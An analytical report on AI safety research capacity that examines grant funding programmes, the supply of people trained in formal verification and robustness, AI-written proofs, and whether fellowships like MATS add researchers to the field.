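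A newer American programme, NSF's *AI Forge*, covers interpretability, control and robustness, with a focus on national security. NSF runs it with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to DARPA (2026), the programme grew out of the White House's AI Action Plan, and its research topics came partly from a workshop with eight frontier AI companies. In the autumn of 2026 it offered American universities one-year awards of about $1.5 million. The official announcement, as quoted by Granted AI, justifies the programme much as the economists do, on the grounds that the problems "lack immediate commercial applications".

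The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) funds several kinds of research. AISI's *Grants* describes a Challenge Fund that offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project, and an earlier programme that chose 20 projects on how society can withstand AI failures. Canada and Australia contribute to AISI's Alignment Project. ARIA, another British agency, has a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. Manifund's list leaves out the European Union's research programmes, so it doesn't give a world total.

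### Who applied to the Alignment Project?

The Alignment Project offers the clearest view of demand for this kind of funding. UK AISI launched it in July 2025 with £15 million for research on how to stop AI systems from taking or even attempting dangerous actions. According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about 7.5% of applications. By the time it announced the results in February 2026, new partners had raised the fund to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

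The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* reports that the 60 projects came from eight countries. Its list of partners mixes governments, companies and donors:

- **Public bodies:** AISI, UK Research and Innovation, ARIA, and the Australian government's AI Safety Institute. The Canadian AI Safety Institute also takes part, as UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* shows.
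- **Companies and investors:** OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, the Safe AI Fund and Sympatico Ventures.
- **Research charities and donors:** the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures, Renaissance Philanthropy and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund.

Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. If AISI awarded the full £27 million, the average grant was £450,000. Some recipients came from well outside machine learning. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying rules and incentives for controlling AI systems, and Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are trying to make training more predictable.

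In February 2026 the government said the second round would open that summer, and UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* still gave that date in March. By August, applications were closed and AISI said a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. A researcher who missed the first round and spent the spring preparing for the second would have had to look for other funding.

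More than 800 applications show that many people would do alignment research if somebody paid for it, which is evidence against the idea that lack of interest keeps the field small. But the 740 projects AISI turned away may not all have been good. The first stage asked for a problem statement of up to 500 words and short answers on plans and costs, so a weak or half-formed idea took little effort to submit. Some applicants may also have described their existing work to suit the fund, and others might have done the same research with other funding.

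The shortlist is more informative but still hard to interpret. AISI judged 101 proposals good enough to develop further, then funded 59% of them. It may have rejected the other 41 because of their quality or because the budget ran out.

A smaller competition separates these possibilities better. Manifund reports that the grantmaking.ai programme received 581 applications in 2026. Reviewers endorsed 91 of them, but the programme's $1 million paid for only 33 projects. The shortage of money therefore limited projects that the reviewers considered good, as well as weaker ones.

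Large donors seem to have the opposite problem. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving began looking for people to found new AI safety organisations, with funding from $200,000 to more than $200 million. A funder that has to advertise for founders probably has more money than projects it wants to fund. This fits 80,000 Hours' view that the field lacks managers. The field can be short of both money for junior researchers and senior people to employ them.

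### Can a researcher build a career on grants?

A grant may be large enough to fund a project but too short to support a career. Suppose a researcher needs five years of support and has an 80% chance of renewing each grant. With one-year grants, the researcher needs four renewals, so the chance of being funded for all five years is 0.8⁴, or 41%. With two-year grants, the researcher needs only two renewals, and the chance rises to 64%. A professor with one of AI Forge's one-year awards would have the same difficulty promising to support a doctoral student.

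Many individual grants are also small. BlueDot had made 1,276 grants by November 2026, nearly all of them that year, averaging about $7,200. The average grant would pay for about two weeks of work at $170,000 a year, the median starting salary in industry for new computing doctorates in 2023. BlueDot's career transition grants are larger, generally from $20,000 to $200,000. Either kind can help someone test an interest in the field, but the recipient will soon need an employer or another grant.

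A company's job offer may well expire before a slow funder decides on a grant. Schmidt Sciences closed two calls for reliability research in May 2026 and promised decisions that summer, but had announced no recipients by November. BlueDot is faster, taking 12 days on average to decide on a transition grant.

UK AISI's payment terms favour established employers. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* requires applicants to belong to a university, nonprofit or company, and AISI normally reimburses each month's costs once the project has reported on its milestones. A university can cover salaries while it waits, but a new nonprofit needs savings to do so. In exceptional cases, AISI may make one advance payment.

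Relying on a few funders adds another risk. Coefficient Giving accounts for 72% of the 2025 total in Manifund's list and 54% of the amount expected in 2026. Its money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz is also providing $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round, and he is a backer of Lightcone Commons. Coefficient Giving gave BlueDot $25.6 million over three years. A researcher with grants from Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and BlueDot would have three funders, but each of them gets some of its money from Moskovitz.

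Such links make a second funder less useful as insurance. If two independent funders each have a 20% chance of refusing a renewal, the chance that both refuse is 4%. But if both refuse whenever a shared donor loses interest, and there is a 20% chance of that, the second funder offers no protection.

Funders have cut or paused some kinds of support even while total giving was rising, so growth in the field's overall budget doesn't guarantee that any particular kind will continue. The Long-Term Future Fund, one of the main sources of small grants, made between 100 and 200 grants a year until 2024 but only 20 in 2025, and closed in August 2026. Its successor started with about $1 million. The Future of Life Institute has paused its doctoral fellowship while it reconsiders the programme.

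Larger organisations can protect their staff from some of this. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, raised more than $30 million from several funders in 2025 and planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30. The group says in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) that having varied funders lets it offer long-term posts and survive changes in funding. But one of its funders was the Frontier Model Forum's shrinking fund, and two others, Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, now share a donor.

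Tenured professors face the least risk because they keep their salaries if a funder leaves. Someone who has just finished a doctorate and takes a one-year grant may have to look for work again within months.

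## How many people are trained in verification and robustness?

Universities in the United States and Canada award several times as many doctorates in machine learning as in the subjects closest to formal verification. Few people can write large machine-checked proofs, though AI systems have begun to write them. Robustness researchers are probably easier to find, because a machine learning degree teaches most of what they need. The evidence is counts, rough estimates and interviews, so it describes the supply of trained people but doesn't show that a lack of training led anyone to choose capability research.

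### Doctorates by specialty

The Taulbee Survey records new doctorates by research specialty. Siek and Batten report 2,352 computing doctorates for 2023–24, and departments gave a specialty for 1,807 of them. The last column of the table is only a guide to where reliability researchers might appear.

| Specialty | Doctorates | Share of known specialties | Reliability research it could include |
|---|---|---|---|
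| AI and machine learning | 545 | 30% | Robustness, interpretability, alignment |
| Security | 114 | 6% | Attacks on models, verified cryptography |
| Theory and algorithms | 107 | 6% | Logic, proofs about learning |
| Robotics and vision | 107 | 6% | Robust image recognition, safe control |
| Software engineering | 62 | 3% | Testing, verification of programs |
| Programming languages and compilers | 59 | 3% | Proof assistants, verified compilers |

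No category corresponds to verification or robustness. Someone who proves a compiler correct probably belongs under programming languages, and someone who proves a processor correct probably belongs under hardware. Most of the other graduates in those categories work on something else. Another 146 doctorates fall under "other", more than under software engineering and programming languages combined.

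If half of the graduates in software engineering and programming languages specialised in verification, along with a tenth of those in theory, security and hardware, there would be about 87 such people, or one for every six AI doctorates. These fractions are invented and probably too high. But only 157 of the 314 departments replied to the survey, so the true number of doctorates in every specialty is higher.

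The Computing Research Association published the 2025 specialties as a chart without a table of numbers, and notes that AI and machine learning still had the largest share. Its admissions figures give some idea of future numbers. In the 63 departments with full records, new computer science doctoral students fell from 1,714 in 2021 to 1,446 in 2025, while applications to doctoral programmes rose by 78% between 2022 and 2025. Some of that rise may come from people each applying to more departments, but the number of places clearly isn't limited by a lack of applicants.

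Professors' time is one limit on how many people can be trained. The median programme awards about 0.45 doctorates a year for each tenure-track professor. At that rate, 20 new professors of verification would add about nine doctorates a year, though the first students would take several years to graduate.

### What a verification specialist learns

A verification student has to learn to write specifications. A simple specification has a precondition, which must be true before the program runs, and a postcondition, which must be true when it finishes. For a program that adds the whole numbers from 1 to n, the precondition is that n is a whole number and at least 0. The postcondition is that the total equals n(n + 1)/2.

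The program starts with i = 0 and s = 0. On each pass it increases i by 1 and adds the new i to s, and it stops when i reaches n. A tester can try many values of n but not all of them. To cover every value, the student looks for an invariant, a statement that is true before and after each pass. Here the invariant is s = i(i + 1)/2. It holds at the start, when both sides are 0. If it holds before a pass, the new total is i(i + 1)/2 + (i + 1), which equals (i + 1)(i + 2)/2, so it holds for the new i. When i reaches n, the invariant gives s = n(n + 1)/2, which is the postcondition.

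Invariants for real software are much harder to find. Specialists write the longest arguments in a proof assistant, such as Isabelle, Lean or Rocq, which checks every step. Other tools automate more of the work. In the language Dafny, the user writes the specification and the invariants, and a solver tries to fill in the rest. Donaldson (2026) explains in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* that such a solver can fail after a harmless change, such as renaming a variable, with little indication of why. Model checkers explore every state a system can reach, but ten components with ten states each already have ten billion combinations. Specialists therefore need to know a good deal about how the tools work internally.

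Someone who has spent years with one set of verification tools may have to relearn a lot to use another. The verification company Galois complains in *Formal Verification Has Become Essential* that the field has dozens of incompatible mathematical descriptions of the programming language C and related parts of computing.

The best-known example of the labour verification takes is seL4, an operating system kernel, the central program that controls access to a computer's memory and hardware. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, puts the work at 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of Isabelle for 8,700 lines of C, or about 435 lines of C per person-year. At that rate, verifying a million lines would take about 2,300 person-years. Donaldson cites evidence that the length of a proof grows with the square of the length of the statement it proves, so the true figure could be higher.

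When the seL4 team later added one feature to the kernel, checking the kernel again took about a person-year. The kernel has about 23 lines of proof, written in Isabelle, for each line of code, while CompCert, a verified compiler, has a little over five.

These difficulties can drive away people who already have the training. Donaldson, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, worked mainly on formal methods from 2003 to 2015 before moving to fuzzing, which tests software with large numbers of random inputs. Fuzzing quickly found real bugs in programs with millions of lines. A colleague in formal methods had advised, "if you want to have impact, change field". This is only one case, but he left for practical results, not money, and moved to another kind of reliability research.

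### How many people can write such proofs?

Nobody appears to have counted them. Kleppmann's "wild guess" is "maybe a few hundred people in the world". Petre (2026), in *FME Guidelines for Teaching Formal Methods*, estimates that fewer than 300,000 of the world's 30 million or more software engineers can apply formal methods. The two numbers differ about a thousandfold, partly because Petre includes techniques much easier than writing a proof like seL4's. Petre's estimate is also rough, and it comes from a presentation arguing for more teaching of formal methods.

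Petre also estimates that 15–25% of all universities and 60–80% of research-intensive ones teach formal methods, often as an optional course or part of another course. *A Survey of Formal Methods Courses in European Higher Education* (Oliveira, 2004) provides the firmest count, though it is old. It found 117 courses at 58 institutions in 13 countries, with at least 91 teachers. The survey counted courses rather than graduates, and without a repeat survey it is hard to say whether teaching has grown.

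Formal methods have a small place in the standard curriculum. CS2023, an international set of guidelines for computer science degrees, includes them in two of its 17 subject areas, as elective material. Petre and colleagues want formal methods to have their own area and plan to work on the proposal until 2028. More teaching hours alone may not be enough. In *Teaching Formal Methods*, Foster (2023) reviews ten years of research on how to teach the subject and calls it difficult to teach well.

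Petre blames a shortage of trained people, rather than weak demand or poor tools, for the limited use of formal methods in industry. Companies often hire students before they finish their degrees, and many students expect the mathematics to be too hard. Kleppmann argues instead that, for most software, the expected cost of bugs is lower than the cost of the proofs that would remove them, and that users bear much of the cost of bugs. If that is right, most employers have had little reason to hire specialists, and students have had little reason to specialise.

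Both explanations could be true, but of different employers. Amazon spent four years building a verified version of the software that decides who may access its cloud services, and Petre says it hires 60 formal methods specialists. Such a company may struggle to fill its posts while most others offer none. Vacancy and salary records for verification jobs could show how much each explanation matters, but Petre and Kleppmann give neither.

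### Which skills carry over to neural networks?

In most uses, a neural network has no written specification of correct behaviour. For example, no formula defines which arrangements of pixels show a dog, so nobody can prove that a network recognises dogs correctly.

Specialists can still specify part of the behaviour, such as resistance to tiny changes in a picture. They can often specify more when a network controls a machine, because engineers know which states are dangerous and where the machine should settle. One way to prove that it settles is to find a Lyapunov function, a quantity V that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and that falls at every step. For example, if a system's distance x from its target halves at each step, then V = x² falls to a quarter of its previous value.

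Nobody could guess a suitable function V for a network controlling a power grid. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* describes an alternative called a neural certificate, in which researchers train a second network to act as V and then use software to check that it meets the conditions. Training may produce a bad certificate, but a sound checker will not accept it. The guarantee still depends on the mathematical model of the grid, so somebody must also understand how real grids behave.

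Ordinary verification skills apply more directly to the software around a network. Donaldson's Keystone project, run by Imperial and the Swiss university EPFL, aims to verify the software that runs language models for users. This software has an unusually clean specification, because the model's calculation for the next token is a definite mathematical function of its parameters and the tokens so far. The team can try to prove that fast, heavily optimised software computes that same function. The proof would not show whether the model's answer is true or harmless.

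A verification specialist who moves into machine learning brings experience with logic, solvers and making assumptions carefully. The habit of finding invariants is less useful, because a network's parameters, unlike a program's variables, don't have meanings chosen by a programmer. The specialist also has to learn how training works and how to reason about probabilities.

### Training in robustness and statistics

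Robustness researchers rarely need a proof assistant, but they do need statistics to estimate how often a model will fail in use.

Suppose a medical model misreads 1% of clear scans and 20% of blurred ones. At a hospital where 10% of scans are blurred, its error rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%. At a clinic where half are blurred, the same model's error rate is 10.5%. A researcher has to notice that the hospital's average obscures the high error rate on blurred scans, test the two groups separately, and recalculate the rate for the clinic.

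The researcher must also know how far to trust the answer. If the hospital's test included only 50 blurred scans and the model misread 10, the true error rate on blurred scans could plausibly be from 11% to 33%, which would put the clinic's overall rate between about 6% and 17%. Someone has to collect more blurred scans to narrow these ranges, because better software can't do it.

People trained in robustness are even harder to count than verification specialists. Many are among the 545 graduates in AI and machine learning, and others are counted under vision or security. The Taulbee Survey covers departments of computer science, computer engineering and information, so it misses most statisticians. There also seems to be no survey of how many machine learning degrees teach robustness or the design of reliable tests. Robustness research needs much the same training as capability research,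 so a shortage of basic training explains the amount of robustness research less well than it explains the amount of verification research.

### Proofs written by AI

AI has sharply reduced the human labour needed to write proofs. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (September 2026) reported that Claude, working largely on its own, had produced the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, a task mathematicians had been working on since 2024. Claude took 11 days, and the proof is 13 million lines of Lean.

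The following month, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries, in a collaboration with the company Theorem. According to the Russian technology news site OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the project automatically turned the libraries' existing fuzz tests into specifications. The proofs have to cover every input up to a set size, while a fuzz test tries only some of them.

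Claude proved that the programs would finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) notes that the guarantee is limited to 239 entry points into the libraries, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a mathematical model of one type of processor and operating system. OpenNET reports that the work also uncovered hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

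The proofs came to about 180 million lines, 900 times as many as seL4's. This comparison slightly overstates Claude's achievement, because a machine may write longer proofs than a person would, and because the seL4 team proved that the kernel does what its specification says, which is more demanding than proving that a program doesn't crash. An image library could be proven never to crash and still always return the wrong picture. But Claude also showed that the Linux kernel's version of the compression program zlib follows its published standard, which is a much stronger result than showing that it doesn't crash.

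Proof is unusually well suited to automation. Donaldson explains that when an AI system suggests steps that make no sense, the proof assistant rejects them, so only time and computing power are wasted. People without years of training can benefit too. Donaldson had never used Lean before, but completed a sizeable proof in it with AI's help.

The funder ARIA started its Safeguarded AI programme in 2024 to show that advanced AI could work in critical industries under mathematical guarantees. It also hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper". In May 2026 Ammann, the programme's director, published a revised plan. General AI models had improved faster than expected, so ARIA moved the £18 million it had set aside for fine-tuning models into tools for writing and checking proofs. An international agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely,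 so the programme now focuses on making society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity.

There is some evidence that verified software resists attack. Ammann points to an earlier American military programme in which seL4 and other verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. The new plan shifts money from machine learning towards logic, databases and designing tools that help people review proofs. But by May, ARIA had allocated all the funding for tools, and only some of the money for applications remained.

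### Does the shortage move to specifications?

If AI can write the proofs, people who can specify what to prove may become scarce. A proof assistant can't catch a mistake in the specification. Suppose someone specifies a sorting program by requiring that its output be in ascending order, but forgets to require that it contain the same items as the input. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and a proof assistant will accept a proof that it does.

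Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that specification and modelling have already become the bottleneck. *Intent Formalization* (2026) similarly describes verification tools as idle for lack of specifications to check. Anthropic's library project largely avoided this problem, because "does not crash" is a sensible requirement for almost any program. According to *ProofStudio* (2026), Anthropic lists the adequacy of its specifications and machine models among the limits of the work.

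One objection is that specifications are much less work than proofs. Kleppmann expects writing them to take expertise and careful thought, but to be "vastly easier and quicker" than writing a proof by hand. A reader of *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse*, a LessWrong post, gives the example of a sandbox, a closed area in which a computer runs untrusted programs. Specifying all of Linux would be a huge task, but it is easy to specify that no program in the sandbox may write to a file outside it.

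The post itself is more pessimistic about old software. The only record of what a program should do may be in old emails, bug reports or its users' habits, and an AI system that never sees these can't account for it. Another commenter replies that AI will eventually redesign whole systems around simpler goals, such as producing electricity safely, so nobody will need to reconstruct the requirements of each old part. That might work in the long run, but it won't help a bank or hospital that needs secure software next year.

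AI can also help write specifications. *Specula* (2026) describes a system of AI agents that write specifications of existing system code and check them without human help. *AuXSpec* (2026) trains models to turn written programming problems into formal specifications. Amster and Baker's *claimcheck* (2026) is designed to catch specifications that don't match their requirements. One model translates a formal specification back into English without seeing the original requirement, and a second judges whether the translation and the requirement mean the same thing. Amster and Baker also built a benchmark of 3,234 pairs of requirements and formal statements to measure these mismatches.

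In the sorting example, a tool like claimcheck could notice the missing condition only if the original request had said to keep every item. Some requirements also can't be expressed in the available language. Wayne (2026), in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, points this out about TLA+, a language for specifying the design of complex systems. A TLA+ property, such as "two traffic lights are never green at once", is true or false of a single run of a system. A requirement that a model give bad advice in fewer than one in 10,000 conversations concerns many runs, so it needs a different kind of specification. Ammann's programme is trying to develop specifications that include probabilities.

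The shortage is therefore likely to ease first for ordinary software with clear requirements. It will probably last longest for the behaviour of general-purpose AI models, where people have not yet agreed on requirements precise enough to translate into a formal specification. Donaldson expects AI to leave the field with fewer deep experts and many more people who know enough to be effective. If so, the number of people who can write a proof like seL4's will become a poor measure of how much verification a country or company can do.

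### Too few people to supervise newcomers

In late 2025, MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about staffing in AI safety. The interviewees described plenty of talented junior researchers but too few senior people to supervise them. Even a well-funded organisation could not grow quickly, because each senior researcher can supervise only a few newcomers well.

Employers responded by hiring people who needed little supervision and relying heavily on recommendations from trusted colleagues. This makes it hard for a capable outsider to get started. Some larger organisations did have people available to supervise, but internal limits on staff numbers stopped them from hiring.

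These are impressions from interviews with organisations that MATS chose. MATS also asks for donations, so it has an interest in how people see the field's needs. But the reported shortage of supervisors is more believable because it is slightly awkward for an organisation that mainly trains newcomers.

The shortage can persist even while the field trains people successfully. Suppose 100 supervisors each train three newcomers over five years, and half of those newcomers become supervisors. The number of supervisors will grow to 250, or by 20% a year. If total staff grow by 26% a year, roughly the rate for technical AI safety between 2022 and 2025, they will multiply by 3.2 over the same period, and each supervisor will have more people to look after. The training numbers are invented, but a fast-growing field will have this problem whenever it takes years to train a supervisor.

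Experienced leaders are scarce in verification too. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* predicts that the most senior researchers will be nearly impossible to recruit for a new programme at short notice, partly because many doubt the value of AI. Younger professors would have to leave demanding jobs, in some cases before getting tenure. One researcher who replied to the post bet that individual American university groups already produce more people well trained for this work than all AI safety fellowships combined. The researcher gave no figures and was inviting funders to get in touch, but university groups do already have supervisors.

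AI may make the shortage worse. The people MATS interviewed said that experienced engineers got more out of AI coding tools than juniors, who often accepted badly designed code. The interviewees expected demand for junior technical staff to fall within two to five years. Employers could then do more research while hiring fewer newcomers, but future supervisors learn to run projects in those junior jobs.

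## Where do people go after AI safety fellowships?

Most people who finish a well-known AI safety fellowship go on to work in AI safety. MATS, one of the largest programmes, says that 75% of its fellows who finished before 2026 now work in AI safety or security. But many of them were heading for the field before they applied. Nobody appears to have published a comparison with similar applicants who were not accepted, so the available figures give little idea of how many fellows would have entered the field anyway.

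### How MATS works

A MATS fellow spends about three months on a research project under a mentor who works in the field. The winter 2027 cohort will run for 12 weeks. Fellows will receive $6,400 a month plus housing, meals and travel, and those on technical tracks can spend up to $16,000 a month on computing power. The stipend comes to about $77,000 a year, less than half the median starting salary in industry for new computing PhDs in 2023. Terms change between cohorts, and MATS's first autumn cohort, in 2026, ran for ten weeks at $5,000 a month.

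According to MATS's *Winter 2026*, a research manager meets most fellows and mentors every week to help plan the work and deal with obstacles. Fellows usually write a research plan halfway through and present their results at a closing symposium. They can then apply for an extension of six to twelve months at $7,680 a month, and MATS says more than 80% of those who apply get one. Extensions complicate any count of outcomes, because a former fellow on an extension is doing AI safety research but may not have found a job.

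According to MATS, applicants first submit written answers, name two referees and take a 20-minute reasoning test. Those who want to do empirical research then take tests of coding and research judgement. Applicants then choose mentors, who may interview them or set a trial task before ranking them. MATS makes its offers by matching the mentors' rankings with the applicants' own.

About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort, according to MATS (2026). About 600 reached the final stage, 120 received offers and another 63 went on a waiting list. MATS therefore made offers to about 5.5% of all applicants and 20% of those in the final stage. In winter 2023–24, it admitted 63 of 429 applicants, or 15%. Applications grew about fivefold in two and a half years, while places only doubled.

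### What MATS alumni do afterwards

In 2024 MATS surveyed people from its first four cohorts, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. Only 72 people (46%) replied. Of these, 49% had a job or internship in AI alignment or control, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently, for a total of 78%. One respondent (1.4%) was working on AI capabilities, as were two other early alumni who answered too late for the analysis. An independent researcher may have a generous grant or may be living on savings while looking for work, so 49% is a safer estimate than 78% of how many had found a position.

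The low response rate leaves a lot of room for error. If 72 replies were 46% of the total, there were about 157 alumni, and 85 of them did not answer. The 78% amounts to 56 people. If none of the 85 worked on alignment, the true share was 36%, and if all of them did, it was 90%. Neither extreme is likely. If non-respondents were half as likely as respondents to work on alignment, the share was about 57%.

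MATS later reported that 80% of alumni who had finished before 2025 were working on AI safety or security. This may be better evidence than the survey, because MATS said in 2024 that it was also tracing alumni through public information, which doesn't depend on who answers a questionnaire. The newer figure of 75% includes people who finished in 2025. If they were a third of the group and the older alumni stayed at 80%, only 65% of the 2025 graduates were working in the field. They had had less time to find jobs and may also have faced more competition.

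A second survey, in the third quarter of 2025, drew 123 replies, of which 106 were usable for comparing cohorts. The results are difficult to interpret because MATS's table and its written conclusions don't match. According to the conclusions, the share working at an AI safety organisation was between 50% and a little over 80%, depending on the cohort, but combining the cohorts in the table gives 95%. The table also shows 81% of respondents at frontier labs, which would mean that at least three-quarters of all respondents were in both categories. A mistake in coding the answers seems more likely than an overlap that large.

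The written conclusions and the table also conflict over what alumni think they gained. The conclusions rank professional connections and a stronger CV above skills, but in the table research or technical skill comes first with 32 mentions, followed by a stronger CV with 30 and connections with 24. The table is consistent with MATS's 2024 survey, in which 49% said that MATS had helped them in job applications by improving their skills and 38% said that it had given them credentials employers could recognise. MATS advises treating the 2025 survey as an upper limit on the programme's impact, since successful and engaged alumni are more likely to reply.

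The least encouraging results come from people who had received an extension in 2024. MATS contacted all 36 about five months after it ended, and 18 replied. Eleven were working full time on AI safety, four were doing some safety-related work, and three had no job. About a fifth were pursuing a doctorate and a third were doing independent research. Most had hoped to join a frontier lab, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to do so and succeeded. It attributed the unemployment partly to there being fewer safety jobs than people who wanted them. The group is tiny, and hiring has changed since 2024, but mentors had endorsed these people for further support.

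MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* avoids the problem of survey non-response by using a tracker of alumni papers. In the four cohorts from winter 2023–24 to summer 2025, 69 of 116 fellows (59%) who did only the main programme had since published something, compared with 134 of 179 (75%) who also did an extension. Extensions give fellows more time to finish a paper, but they also go to people whose mentors rate them highly, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the extra time alone. In the following cohort, only 12 of 87 fellows had published after about six months.

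### Anthropic, ARENA, SPAR and doctoral fellowships

The four-month Anthropic Fellows Program is closer to a trial period with an employer. Anthropic researchers propose projects, which fellows choose from and develop with a mentor. According to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*, the stipend totals a little more than $65,000. The weekly rate is about 2.6 times MATS's, although MATS also pays for housing and meals.

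According to Anthropic, more than 200 people have taken part in its fellowship since early 2025, and over 65% have published work from it. Over 35% of fellows from past cohorts then joined the company to work full time on AI safety. If that share applies to all 200, more than 70 people have joined, whereas *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated the company's entire technical safety staff at 40. Either Anthropic's safety teams have grown very quickly or the earlier estimate was too low.

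Anthropic's fellows have apparently joined frontier labs at a much higher rate than the 2024 MATS extension group. An obvious reason is that Anthropic has vacancies and has watched each fellow work for months. But without the fellowship, it might have hired some of these people directly, and it would presumably have filled many of the other posts with someone else.

ARENA is a five-week engineering boot camp rather than a research fellowship. It received 571 applications for its May and June 2026 course, and 26 people finished it. By the end, six had full-time jobs in AI safety starting within four months, and another six were being considered for one.

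At that point, ARENA could claim to have directly helped two of 26 people towards a particular job. Counting 12 successes would overstate its effect, because the six people with jobs had all secured them before the course began, and only two of the other six had entered a hiring process because of their time there. Others may benefit later, since 13 were applying for posts or planned to.

ARENA also asked participants how long they would have needed to learn the material alone. The average answer was 9.6 weeks, which suggests that the course saved about a month. One participant thought the main benefit was instead having the structure and motivation to learn the material at all. If many participants would never have learned it on their own, the time saved understates the course's benefit.

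There seem to be no comparable career figures for SPAR. Its part-time online projects are easier to fit around a job or degree than MATS, and some people use them as preparation. In a dataset of fellowship alumni, 13 people moved directly between SPAR and MATS, more than between MATS and any other programme.

Doctoral fellowships pay students for several years, usually while they study at a university that has already admitted them. Most recipients would probably have earned a doctorate anyway, so the useful outcomes to compare are their thesis topics and their first jobs afterwards. These outcomes take years to appear, and published figures for AI safety are scarce.

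### Some people take several fellowships

The dataset covers 647 current and former fellows of nine programmes, including MATS. One researcher compiled it by hand from their profiles. Of the 647, 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other AI safety fellowship. Eighty had done one beforehand and 72 had done one afterwards, so 13 must have done both.

Among MATS alumni, 15% had done another fellowship before and 7% did one after. At ERA, another research fellowship, 10% had done one before and 20% did one after, so ERA seems to be a step towards other programmes more often than MATS is. These figures don't show whether people took a second fellowship because it was a sensible way to spend six months changing careers or because the first did not lead to a job.

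Adding up the results of different programmes can count the same person more than once. Someone who completes SPAR, ARENA and MATS and then joins a safety team can appear among the successes of all three, although the field has gained one researcher. If each programme claims full credit, a funder that supports all of them will overestimate what its money achieved.

The researcher also estimated how many fellows had stayed in AI safety, and that about 30 (4.5%) worked at frontier labs outside the safety teams. These estimates were made quickly, relying partly on AI tools to extract job histories and on personal judgement, without a fixed definition of AI safety work. The dataset is therefore more useful for following people between fellowships than for measuring what share found jobs in the field. It also has no information on people who applied but were never accepted.

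### Why a high placement rate is not an effect

The effect of a fellowship is the difference between what its fellows do and what they would have done without it (the counterfactual). A programme that admitted only people who were certain to enter AI safety anyway would have a placement rate of 100% but no effect on their choice of field.

Fellowships look for people who already want to do safety work. ARENA selects applicants partly on how likely they are to pursue AI safety instead of general AI development, and it advertises mainly where people interested in safety will see it. Eight of its 26 participants in 2026 came from safety jobs or other fellowships. In MATS's 2024 survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. Selecting for existing interest is sensible when a programme has few places, but it produces a high placement rate even if the training has no effect.

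MATS asked the 63 fellows of its winter 2023–24 cohort, as the programme began, what they would most likely have been doing that winter without it. The main answers were:

- **Independent alignment research without a mentor:** 24%
- **A job at a technology company outside alignment:** 21%
- **Alignment research with a mentor:** 13%
- **Taking classes:** 13%

At least 37% of the fellows expected that they would have been doing alignment research anyway. Their answers are more trustworthy than memories collected years later, because they did not yet know how the programme would turn out. But the answers cover only one winter, so the share who would have ended up in the field without the programme could be well above 37% or somewhat below it. A student taking classes might have joined a safety team the following year, while someone doing research alone might have given up.

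Ryan Kidd, a co-director of MATS, views its effect more favourably. He argues that without such programmes, junior researchers would apply for grants, move to a research hub and hope that a mentor answered their emails. He says many of the applicants MATS rejects are proficient researchers or engineers who can't find better options. If he is right, fellowships help people in ways that motivation alone does not. Somebody could test this claim by looking up what the rejected applicants went on to do.

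Alumni often give MATS credit for their work. In the 2024 survey, 78% said that a publication of theirs possibly or probably would not have happened without it. This is limited evidence, because the figure includes people who answered "possibly" and alumni can't know what they would have done otherwise. Some individual cases are more persuasive. Marius Hobbhahn founded the testing organisation Apollo Research after taking part in MATS, where he developed its research plan and found early staff. He says in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that Apollo "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS", though he also credits personal grants and encouragement from other researchers. Founders create jobs for other people, so a few such cases could matter more than the average outcome. But an employee of Coefficient Giving, which funds MATS, selected the testimonials in that piece to illustrate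 successes.

The same article reports a 2023 survey in which the funder asked 329 people who were working on catastrophic risks, or were likely to, to name the four biggest influences on their careers. University groups came first, with 25%, followed by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, with 20%. Only six people, or 2%, named MATS.

That result suggests that many people choose the field earlier, through friends at university or something they read, and that a fellowship then helps them act on the decision. It doesn't show that MATS is ineffective, because the programme had few alumni in 2023. In total, 60% of respondents named a programme or organisation that the funder was supporting. That figure is probably too high for the field as a whole, since the funder ran the survey and found some respondents through those organisations.

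### How many researchers does a fellowship add?

The number of researchers a fellowship adds to AI safety depends on how many fellows would have entered the field without it. If a cohort has *N* fellows, a share *a* of them work in AI safety afterwards, and a share *b* would have done so anyway, the fellowship adds *N*(*a* − *b*) researchers. For example, if 96 of 120 fellows (80%) enter the field and 60 (50%) would have done so anyway, the fellowship adds 36 researchers.

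The 120 matches the number of offers MATS made in summer 2026, and the 80% is close to its published placement rates. The 50% is an assumption, and the table shows how the results change with other values.

| Share who would have entered anyway | Added, if 80% enter | Added, if 75% enter |
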